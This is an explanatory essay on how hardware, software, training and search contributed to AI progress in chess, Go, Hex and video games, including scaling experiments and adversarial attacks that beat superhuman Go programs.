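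Playing strength also depends on whether the extra computing power comes from faster hardware or more parallel hardware. In tests of Stockfish, allowing eight times as long added 218 points, while running eight parallel threads added 179. Parallel threads gain less because they duplicate some work, and because alpha-beta pruning relies on results from earlier moves to decide what to skip later.

### New software on old hardware

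Sixty years of progress in chess seems to have come from better software as well as faster computers, because a modern program would play much better than the old programs did on an old computer. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that uses a traditional evaluation without a neural network. He concluded that it would play at Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850, on a home computer with a 486 processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997.

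Hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine, rather than running it on a 1994 machine, and used old speed tests to work out which computer that limit corresponded to. He also left the program with modern amounts of memory, which overstates how well the old machine would have played. He put the error in his estimates of processing power at about 20%, which is small compared with the difference of two to three orders of magnitude between old and new programs.

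The result undermines Moravec's use of chess to check his estimate of the brain's capacity, because it shows that a player's strength is a poor guide to the processing power behind it. Moravec put Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS and Kasparov's efficiency at one thirtieth. Hippke calculates that 68 MIPS, about 44,000 times less, are enough to match Deep Blue's strength, which would put Kasparov's efficiency below one millionth.

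In work connected with his *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke also tried the reverse, running an old program on new hardware. Rebel 6, a program from the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2415 on a PC of its time. On a modern server it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and winning none. From these results, Hippke estimated that the new hardware had raised Rebel's rating to 2689. This gain of 274 points was 23% of the 1,215-point difference between Rebel on the old PC and Stockfish 13 on a 2020 PC. The percentage is approximate because the ratings come from separate lists. Hardware's share also depends on the period, and Hippke estimates that it is about half over a ten-year span. In another test, Rebel needed about 800 times as long per move to play evenly against Stockfish 13.

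These numbers are hard to reconcile with a regression in which computing power explains 88% of the variation, unless some of the gains attributed to speed came from software. As an invented example, suppose a tenfold increase in speed adds 142 Elo points, and better software adds 14 points a year. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Speed then adds 0.14 × 142, or 19.9 points a year, and software brings the total to 33.9. A regression that includes only computing power would attribute the whole total to speed, giving 33.9 / 0.14, or 242 points per tenfold increase. It would fit the data perfectly even though software produced two fifths of the progress.

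Thompson and colleagues allow for some of this in their conclusion, where they attribute progress to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Grouping the two makes sense because programmers design for the machines they have, and Hippke found that neural-network programs lost more strength on slow computers than Stockfish 8 did. But to estimate what today's programs would gain from faster chips, one needs the experiments rather than the regression.

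### The neural network of 2020

In 2020, the Stockfish developers gave up speed for better evaluation of positions by adding a small neural network, a type of program that learns from examples. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on evaluations that moderate-depth searches had produced for millions of positions. A typical move changes only a small part of the board, so the program can update part of the network instead of recalculating all of it, which makes it fast enough for ordinary processors.

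Even so, the network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The new version still won 24,193 of 60,000 test games against the old one and lost 8,543, a lead of 93 Elo points. If halving the speed lowered the rating by 73 to 130 points, as the timing experiments suggest, the better evaluation must have added around 165 to 225. The developers removed the traditional evaluation altogether in 2023.

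Training the network took computation, so the improvement still depended partly on hardware. But the training happened before the games, and every user now benefits from the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already gone further in 2017, spending more computation on evaluating each position and less on searching deeply.

Modern programs also skip or shorten lines that merely look unpromising, which alpha-beta pruning alone does not do. In a test from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49 plies. This ratio is only a rough indication of how much work better selection can save, because the two versions skip different lines and their searches to the same depth are not necessarily equal in quality.

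Together, these improvements made Stockfish 15 about 630 points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top program in 2016, when both played very fast games on equal hardware. At 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, the same gain from hardware alone would require computers about 400 times as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which uses Stockfish to study how research effort leads to progress, also finds that the computation needed for a given strength kept falling from 2013 to 2024, with a sharp drop in 2020.

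Chess programs are still improving. Stockfish's developers released version 18 in January 2026 and measured a gain of up to 46 rating points over version 17. They report that version 19, also released in 2026, gained up to 44 more and won over three times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 18. Humans have been far behind for years. In July 2021, Stockfish was rated 3547, 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. By these ratings, Carlsen at his best would score about two points in 100 games against Stockfish, but the comparison is loose because programs earn their ratings mainly by playing each other.

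### Whether this is intelligence

One reading of this history is that no intelligence was involved. *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" Putting machine theology to rest* (Nadin, 2017) argues that AI has come to mean automating tasks associated with intelligence, and that its admirers mistake very effective data processing for something more. The paper is about AI in general, but its description fits chess well. Minimax works by comparing numbers. A clerk who had never seen a chessboard could carry out Turing's algorithm from written instructions, and we would not say the clerk was good at chess. The machine quickly applied an evaluation designed by people who understood the game.

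Plaat takes nearly the opposite view. He presents the methods behind chess and Go programs as an account of how one kind of intelligence works, the kind needed for two-player strategy games. As a student he was taught that computers could never do anything new because they only follow instructions. But the programs he later studied used search and evaluation to find moves that nobody had put into them, and he wondered whether intelligence could be so simple. The mechanical nature of each step is no objection, since each neuron in Kasparov's brain may be mechanical too.

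The two readings differ on whether intelligence lies in a player's results, as Legg and Hutter hold, or in how the player achieves them, which is closer to Chollet's view. Plaat's reading seems better for chess itself, because we call human players intelligent when they choose good moves in unfamiliar positions, and Stockfish does this better than any human. But his reading gives no reason to expect Stockfish to have ability outside chess.

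Stockfish's skill extends only to close relatives of chess, such as Fischer Random Chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled places. Running it a thousand times faster would make it stronger at these games but would not enable it to play Go. People would have to give it the rules of Go and a new evaluation function, and for decades nobody could write a good one for Go.

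## Go and Hex: what training adds to search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. For decades the method that worked in chess produced only weak Go programs.

One reason is the number of moves. The first player has 361 choices and the second has 360, so searching four plies ahead from an empty board involves about 17 billion lines of play, about 11,000 times as many as from a typical chess position.

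Evaluation was the harder problem. A chess program gets a reasonable first estimate of a position by counting pieces, since a queen is nearly always worth more than a knight. Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty moves. Faster hardware let a program look slightly further ahead, but the program still had no good way to judge the positions it reached.

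### Sampling instead of examining every move

Plaat dates the first big change to 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search appeared. Programmers of his generation had learned to examine every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide an attack. The new method deliberately skips most moves. To choose each move, the program repeats four steps thousands of times.

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves with the best results so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
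2. When it reaches a position it has not stored yet, it adds that position to its tree.
3. From there it plays both sides at random until the game ends.
4. It records the result at every position along the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The random games replace a hand-written evaluation, because the rules decide who won. More computing power allows more random games, which makes the average steadier. The typical error in a win rate near one half is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 0.5 after 10,000. But playing more random games doesn't remove every error. If a group survives only when its owner plays the one correct reply among 200 legal moves, a random player will find it once in 200 tries. The program will treat the group as lost until its search tree includes that reply. Monte Carlo tree search was much better than minimax at Go,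 but according to Plaat, programs then stalled at the level of strong amateurs.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo added learned judgement to the search. According to ChessBase, a policy network suggests candidate moves and a value network estimates who is winning. The policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million examples, and AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips.

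The philosopher Holger Lyre (2019) writes in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* that almost all experts expected Deep Blue's victory, because faster computers were bound to calculate further ahead than any person. He contrasts this with AlphaGo's victory, which surprised much of the field. Hardware trends were therefore a better guide to progress in chess than in Go, although AlphaGo also depended on hardware. Plaat notes that neural networks had seemed too slow and inaccurate for games until graphics chips made larger ones practical.

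In 2017 DeepMind trained its next program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games, starting from only the rules. According to Lyre, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and reached the strength of the version that had beaten Lee. It then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) developed the method into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

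1. A neural network starts with random parameters. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move, p, and a value, v, between −1 for an expected loss and +1 for an expected win.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before every move it runs a tree search that favours moves with a high p and uses v in place of random games. The share of the search that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
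3. The game ends with a result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that v moves towards z and p moves towards π.
5. It plays further games with the adjusted network.

In symbols, step 4 reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the parameters and the last term keeps them from growing too large. If the network gave a position a value of 0.5 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25, a large error. If p gave a move 20% and the search gave it 60%, the second term pushes the network towards 60%.

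The search looks ahead, so π is usually better than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to produce something close to π without searching, so the next search starts from a better guess. The results of searches done during training therefore become part of the network and are available in every later game.

Training AlphaZero took a great deal of processing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network on those games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours. Generating the games up to that point took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

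### Fewer positions, better judged

The fully trained AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, with one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many.

The conditions did not suit Stockfish, which had only 1 GB of memory for storing analysed positions and could not save time on easy moves for hard ones. DeepMind (2018) later reported a match of 1,000 games at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. This lead of about 50 points is smaller but much harder to blame on the conditions.

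Blocked positions, in which neither side can break through, are an example of this better judgement. The blog post *How AlphaZero Wins* explains that even good traditional engines may rate White two or three pawns ahead in such a position, because they count material and cannot search far enough to detect that neither side can make progress. AlphaZero's network rates these positions as drawn without a deep search, because nearly all its self-play games from similar positions ended in draws.

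AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, but it probably did more arithmetic during the match. It ran a large neural network on each position, using four TPUs that can each perform tens of trillions of simple operations per second. Its win is evidence against the idea that strength depends on how many positions a program examines, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero won with less processing power.

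### How strength grows with training in Hex

AlphaZero took too much compute for most researchers to train it repeatedly with different compute budgets. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. The rules are simple and the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using networks that ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other. MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, set the top of the scale.

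On every board, the best models followed the same pattern. With very little training compute, they played no better than random. Beyond a certain point, they gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until they reached perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones could train a nearly perfect 9×9 player in about three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, an 11×11 player would take 49 times as long, or about six days, and a 13×13 player would take about ten months.

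Jones could also predict results on larger boards from results on smaller ones. This strongly supports lawful growth, at least for one method and one game. But the same law implies that a modestly harder problem can use up a very large increase in computing power.

He then varied how much the finished models searched during play. Training with ten times as much compute let a model reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the inference compute, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Suppose training a program takes a million units of computation and each move takes 150. Training with ten times the compute uses nine million more units and reduces each move to 10, so the extra training saves computation overall after about 64,000 moves. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training, because search has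 to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for all positions.

Jones also describes a toy model, suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that would explain why extra compute helps so regularly. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. In general, a player with compute A beats one with compute B with probability A/(A + B). The numbers stand for strategies of varying quality, so a player with more compute has more chances to find a good one.

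Jones reports that a model with twice its opponent's compute does win about two thirds of the time, but he warns that the agreement may be a coincidence. It is also only approximate, since a slope of 500 points gives a 70% win rate for a doubling of compute. He had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, which might have indicated that a model had discovered a key idea, but he saw no jumps. But a smooth curve doesn't rule out such discoveries, because many small ones at different times would also produce it.

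### Other games, and networks that are too large

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated this kind of experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They defined a player's strength, γ, so that a player with twice its opponent's γ scores twice as many points as the opponent. They found γ ∝ C^0.55 in both games, where C is training compute. Since an Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.55 × 400 = 220 Elo points.

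| Game | Elo points for ten times the training compute | Expected score against a player with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 0.95 |
| Connect Four | 220 | 0.78 |
| Pentago | 220 | 0.78 |
| Toy model | 400 | 0.91 |

Neumann and Gros don't know why the slope is so much steeper in Hex, though they mention the type of game and the design of the networks as possible reasons. The law is regular within each game, but researchers have to measure its slope again for a new game or method.

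They also found that training compute is best split between a larger network and more training. When the budget grows tenfold, the best network size grows about fourfold. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of games, so in these experiments extra capacity partly made up for limited experience.

Larger networks do not always play better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The models had not reached perfect play, since Oware models trained with other settings became stronger.

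Their explanation starts from Zipf's law, a pattern first noticed in word frequencies. Here it means that the tenth most common position in AlphaZero's games occurs roughly a tenth as often as the most common. Networks learn the common positions best. In Connect Four these are mostly openings, which are very important and hard to work out by search. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces as they go, so many games pass through the same nearly empty boards. The largest Oware networks became very accurate on these endings, which a simple search could have handled, and got worse at openings they had already learned. Neumann and Gros suggest that the endings crowd out the openings because the correct values of endings stay fixed while the estimated values of openings keep shifting during training. This remains a hypothesis, since removing late positions from the training data did not fix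 the problem.

### Playing without search

If training can replace search, a network with enough training should play well without searching. With search switched off, KataGo, a free Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does, plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. Its developers and volunteers have trained it for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a graphics chip for data centres.

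DeepMind went further in chess with *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on positions from human games that Stockfish had already evaluated. The trained network chooses a move without exploring any continuations. Stockfish did its searching before the game, when it evaluated the training positions. Neumann and Gros point out that the choice of examples also mattered. The network solved more chess puzzles when it trained on all positions equally often than when common positions appeared more often, as they do in human games. Someone playing against such a network could therefore tell very little about how much processing power had gone into its moves.

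### How amateurs' tactics beat superhuman programs

A program can be far stronger than any human and still be far from perfect. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) proves the result of perfect play on small boards and reports that the proofs grow about tenfold with every two or three added points. Even a 6×6 board, with a tenth of the points of a full one, is too large to solve so far. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) discusses a related distinction, from Zhou and Riis, between champions, which beat strong opponents, and experts, which have truly mastered a game.

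Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer Go rules. A simple rule against early passing completely stopped this attack.

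Their second adversary was harder to stop. It places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly encircles that ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it typically estimates its probability of winning at over 99% until just before the capture, sometimes only one move before.

Training this adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one pass of the tree search. At that setting, KataGo is well beyond the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. So about 2,400 times as much search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

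The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every amateur. An Elo rating cannot represent such a cycle, because it ranks all players on a single scale. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the tactic from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without computer help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

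KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost always lost, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, the attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points. One result in the table, for the December 2023 network at the higher search setting, comes from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

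| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used some form of the ring. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. This adversary was trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits, although more search was a better defense against this attack than against the ring.

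Each defence worked against known attacks but failed against new versions, even ones that people could hardly tell from the old. Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely has a reason to build such rings, so neither side learns to punish the mistake. Playing more games of the same kind on a faster computer would not necessarily fix this.

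### Strength without understanding

Tseng and colleagues say that the programs do not represent a feature of the board that amateurs easily learn, which is more precise than saying that they don't understand Go. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* denies that they are even superhuman, since KataGo lost from positions that a weak human player could have won. Lyre's analysis of AI, written before these experiments, also gives a reason to distinguish strength from understanding. He treats the ability to learn by oneself, the ability to generalise, and the connection between a system's symbols and what they mean as separate dimensions, so a system can improve in one without improving in the others.

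Defenders can reply that humans have blind spots too. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move went against what players had believed for centuries and helped the program win. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits the move with opening new strategies for people who play and study Go. Generations of professionals had overlooked it, but nobody concludes that they didn't understand the game.

The comparison with humans is also unfair to KataGo in one respect, because its parameters stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it for what would have taken one chip years. A human professional who forgot each game as soon as it ended might also lose to some strange tactics if an adversary trained against them for millions of games, but nobody has tried this.

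But people can repair this kind of mistake far more easily. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, and that the defence carries over to rings of other shapes. KataGo still lost to variations after training on many examples. People generalise better from little experience, an ability that Chollet's definition of intelligence measures and an Elo rating does not. The programs are superhuman in ordinary play, but their understanding of captures is narrower than their results suggest.

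### One algorithm, separate players

AlphaZero is more general than Deep Blue or the 2017 version of Stockfish, in which programmers wrote much of the chess knowledge by hand. The same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go with almost identical settings. DeepMind changed only how the program represented each game's board and moves, and how much randomness it added to explore new moves.

Only the training method is general, however. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters each time. The Go network cannot play chess, and its millions of games did not shorten the chess network's training.

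## Video games: how much practice a system needs and what carries over

AlphaZero acquired its skill by playing 21 million training games. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. Video games allow a closer comparison between machines and people, because both can play from the same screen for the same number of hours. They are also harder in one respect, because a system that sees only the screen has to discover what its actions do, whereas AlphaZero knew the rules and could work out the result of any move.

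### Learning from the screen and the score

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program, developed at DeepMind, became known as DQN, short for deep Q-network.

1. A neural network receives the latest screen images and outputs a value, Q, for each possible joystick action. Q estimates the points the player will collect from then on, with later points counting slightly less.
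2. The program usually takes the action with the highest value, and sometimes a random one in case it has overlooked something better.
3. It stores the screen, the action, the points gained and the next screen.
4. It regularly draws a random batch of stored experiences and adjusts the network to bring each old estimate closer to a target.

The target is

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next screen, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount a little below 1. Suppose the network valued an action at 5, the action earned 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 6. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the estimate of 5 was too low and the program raises it. Points therefore gradually raise the values of the actions that led up to them.

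The random batches matter because consecutive screens are nearly identical, so training a network on them in order gives it too little variety. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN's performance deteriorated severely without replaying old experience. With replay, DQN found some clever strategies. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the wall. Lyre reports that DQN's developers did not know this trick, although experienced Atari players did.

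Researchers compare scores across games by setting random play at 0 and a professional human tester at 1. The tester had about two hours to practise each game. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which is 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Ye and colleagues give its mean score as 2.20 and its median as 0.96, so it roughly reached the tester's level with about 500 times as much practice.

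DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play. *GDI* (2021) points out that people have set world records within months or a few years. The human benchmark is also a low bar, since it is the score of a tester with two hours of practice. When *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measured agents against human world records instead, Agent57's median score was only 44%.

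### The two-hour benchmark

The Atari 100K benchmark limits agents to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 111 minutes of play per game, about as long as the tester practiced.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, did poorly under this limit. It learns its own model of a game and runs a tree search inside it, but it trains the model only on rewards, move choices and estimates of future reward. Two hours of play contain too few of these signals. Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero also trains the model to predict the next situation after each action. This prediction must match the network's representation of the actual next screen, which gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of one. EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example,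 a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. Finally, EfficientZero uses its current model to correct estimates based on games it played when it was weaker.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) refined the search and the reuse of old experience. The table gives the paper's comparison of several agents and adds DQN and a 2026 method.

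| Agent | Hours of play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 926 | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| MuZero | 1.9 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero | 1.9 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 1.9 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 1.9 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| Controlled bootstrapping (2026) | 1.9 | 1.80 | 1.05 |

The mean scores make the results look better than they are. EfficientZero scored 414 in Breakout, against 30.5 for the tester and 1.7 for random play, so its normalized score was (414 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7), or 14.3. Its normalized score in Seaquest was 0.02. The mean of the two is over 7, although the agent barely learned Seaquest. Many researchers therefore prefer the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results.

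Progress on the benchmark has slowed. The last method in the table comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Its interquartile mean is 1.07, against 1.05 for BBF, and it beats the tester in 14 of the 26 games. The paper does not compare it with either version of EfficientZero. The 2024 version has a higher mean and median and beats the tester in 15 games. Outside this benchmark, long training is still normal. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses 200 million frames per game, as DQN did.

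### Computation in place of practice

BBF, the agent introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), shows most clearly how agents came to need so much less play. Its network has 15 wide layers, where DQN's had a few small ones, and it trains far more intensively on each experience. BBF adjusts its network eight times per action, 32 times as often as DQN, which does so once every four actions. Over a whole training run BBF still makes fewer adjustments, 800,000 against DQN's 12.5 million, but each one takes more computation because the network is larger.

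A BBF run uses half of an A100 graphics chip for ten hours, or five GPU-hours. EfficientZero used four graphics chips for 8.5 hours, or 34 GPU-hours, along with 512 processor cores. IRIS, an agent that learns inside a model of the game, used half an A100 for a week and scored lower than either. So with the same two hours of experience, agents that used more computation did not necessarily learn more.

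Adding computation alone can make an agent worse. A network trained repeatedly on the same few hours of play tends to fit its early experience too closely and then has trouble learning anything new. The 2026 paper on controlled bootstrapping traces part of the problem to a small number of parameters that grow much larger than the rest, with the gap widening as the agent reuses old experience more often. To limit overfitting, BBF periodically moves part of its network halfway back to random values and completely resets the final layers. The performance of SR-SPR, an earlier agent with milder resets, collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged its network.

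*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compared two ways of giving BBF about five times as many parameters. All versions had the same two hours of play and made two adjustments per action.

| Version | Parameters | Computation | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BBF | 39 million | 1 | 0.84 |
| One wider network | 210 million | 14 | 0.72 |
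| Five networks that average their estimates | 195 million | 8.1 | 0.96 |

Averaging helps because the five networks make partly different mistakes. The gain is modest for eight times the computation, and the five-network version beat the original in only 15 of the 26 games. But the wider network used even more computation and did worse, which is hard to reconcile with any simple law that more processing power means more skill.

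In some games, no amount of study makes up for missing experience. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. Random play and EfficientZero V2 both scored 0, while the tester scored 29.6. An agent that has never crossed the road has no successful attempt to study, and going over its failures on a faster computer doesn't provide one. BBF reached 25.5, so some methods find the first success more easily than others. The gap was also large in Private Eye, a detective game, where the tester scored almost 70,000 and EfficientZero V2 about 100.

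### StarCraft II and Dota 2

When simulated play is easy to generate, developers can use more of it. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar and the OpenAI Five system reached professional level in two of the most popular competitive video games. Both games last much longer than a typical Atari game and hide most of the opponent's actions. Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that a person would need tens of thousands of years to gather as much experience as OpenAI Five.

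In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army and try to destroy the opponent's base. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first played two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, and beat each of them five games to none. Each version of AlphaStar had the equivalent of up to 200 years of practice. All the games were on one map, and both sides played the same race, one of three in the game. AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its units at once, while a person has to move a camera. Komincz then won a live game against a version that had to use the camera. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of its base, and each time AlphaStar turned its whole army around to chase them, which gave him time to build a stronger force.

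DeepMind later trained AlphaStar in a league that included opponents trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. This version played all three races, with a camera view and limits on how fast it could act, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the public servers. DeepMind had therefore recognised, years before the attacks on KataGo, that practising against copies of itself leaves a system with weaknesses.

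OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes and excluded some items, and the program received the state of the game as numbers rather than pictures. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. This record covers only the restricted game, and most of the teams had little time to study their opponent.

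### What people already know

The human tester already had useful knowledge before the two hours of practice. People who see a ladder in a new game expect to climb it, and they avoid spikes. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple game and changed its appearance to mask different kinds of visual information, keeping the underlying task the same. Some changes raised the time people needed to finish from two minutes to more than 20.

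Knowing what ladders and keys are for was part of the advantage, but Dubey and colleagues found that more general assumptions were critical, such as the idea that a scene consists of objects and that things that look alike behave alike. DQN starts with neither assumption, so its network has to learn from pixels alone that the ball in Breakout is an object.

A tenfold slowdown is large, but it can't be compared directly with DQN's need for 500 times as much practice, because the games differ. People playing the altered versions also still knew that they were playing a game, that the keys controlled something on the screen, and that it was worth exploring. The experiment shows that much of people's speed comes from knowledge they had learned earlier or were born with, but not how fast they would be without any of it.

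### Small changes and unfamiliar games

Trained agents often fail after changes that people would hardly notice. In 2017, researchers at the AI company Vicarious trained an agent on Breakout. When they moved the paddle slightly higher up the screen and changed nothing else, the agent's score collapsed. In 2025, Quentin Delfosse and colleagues found that agents can fail even when a game gets easier. Agents trained on Pong had come to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. Their performance dropped sharply when the opponent stood still after hitting the ball.

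These agents had learned a shortcut that kept earning points in training. As with KataGo, more practice of the same kind would therefore not have corrected the mistake.

One remedy is to vary the levels used in practice. Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, lets developers train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained with the 2026 controlled-bootstrapping method on 200 levels per game averaged 0.40 on new levels, where 1 is roughly the best possible score. A standard older method reached 0.33. The paper's comparison gives only the scores on new levels, so part of the shortfall may come from agents playing poorly even on the levels they trained on.

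Another approach is to give the system a world model. Agents in the Dreamer series, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn to predict how a game will develop and then practise in the predicted game. This replaces some real play with computation, although, as Feigenbaum and colleagues point out, errors in the model limit the value of imagined practice. DreamerV3 was the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, which requires a long series of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. It obtained its first diamond after about 17 days of play, in a version of the game where blocks break faster than usual. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, larger world models steadily improved DreamerV3's final performance, so its method made better use of extra capacity than SR-SPR's did. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds entirely from recordings of human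 play, practising only in its world model, though it rarely succeeded.

The same DreamerV3 settings worked on more than 150 tasks, but the agent learned each task from scratch. As with AlphaZero, a general method produced specialized agents. Training one agent on many games at once tests whether skill carries over. DeepMind's SIMA (2024) follows everyday-language instructions such as "climb the ladder" in commercial 3D games. On average, a version trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the omitted game as a version trained only on that game. The tasks typically took about ten seconds, so the result provides little evidence about winning a whole game.

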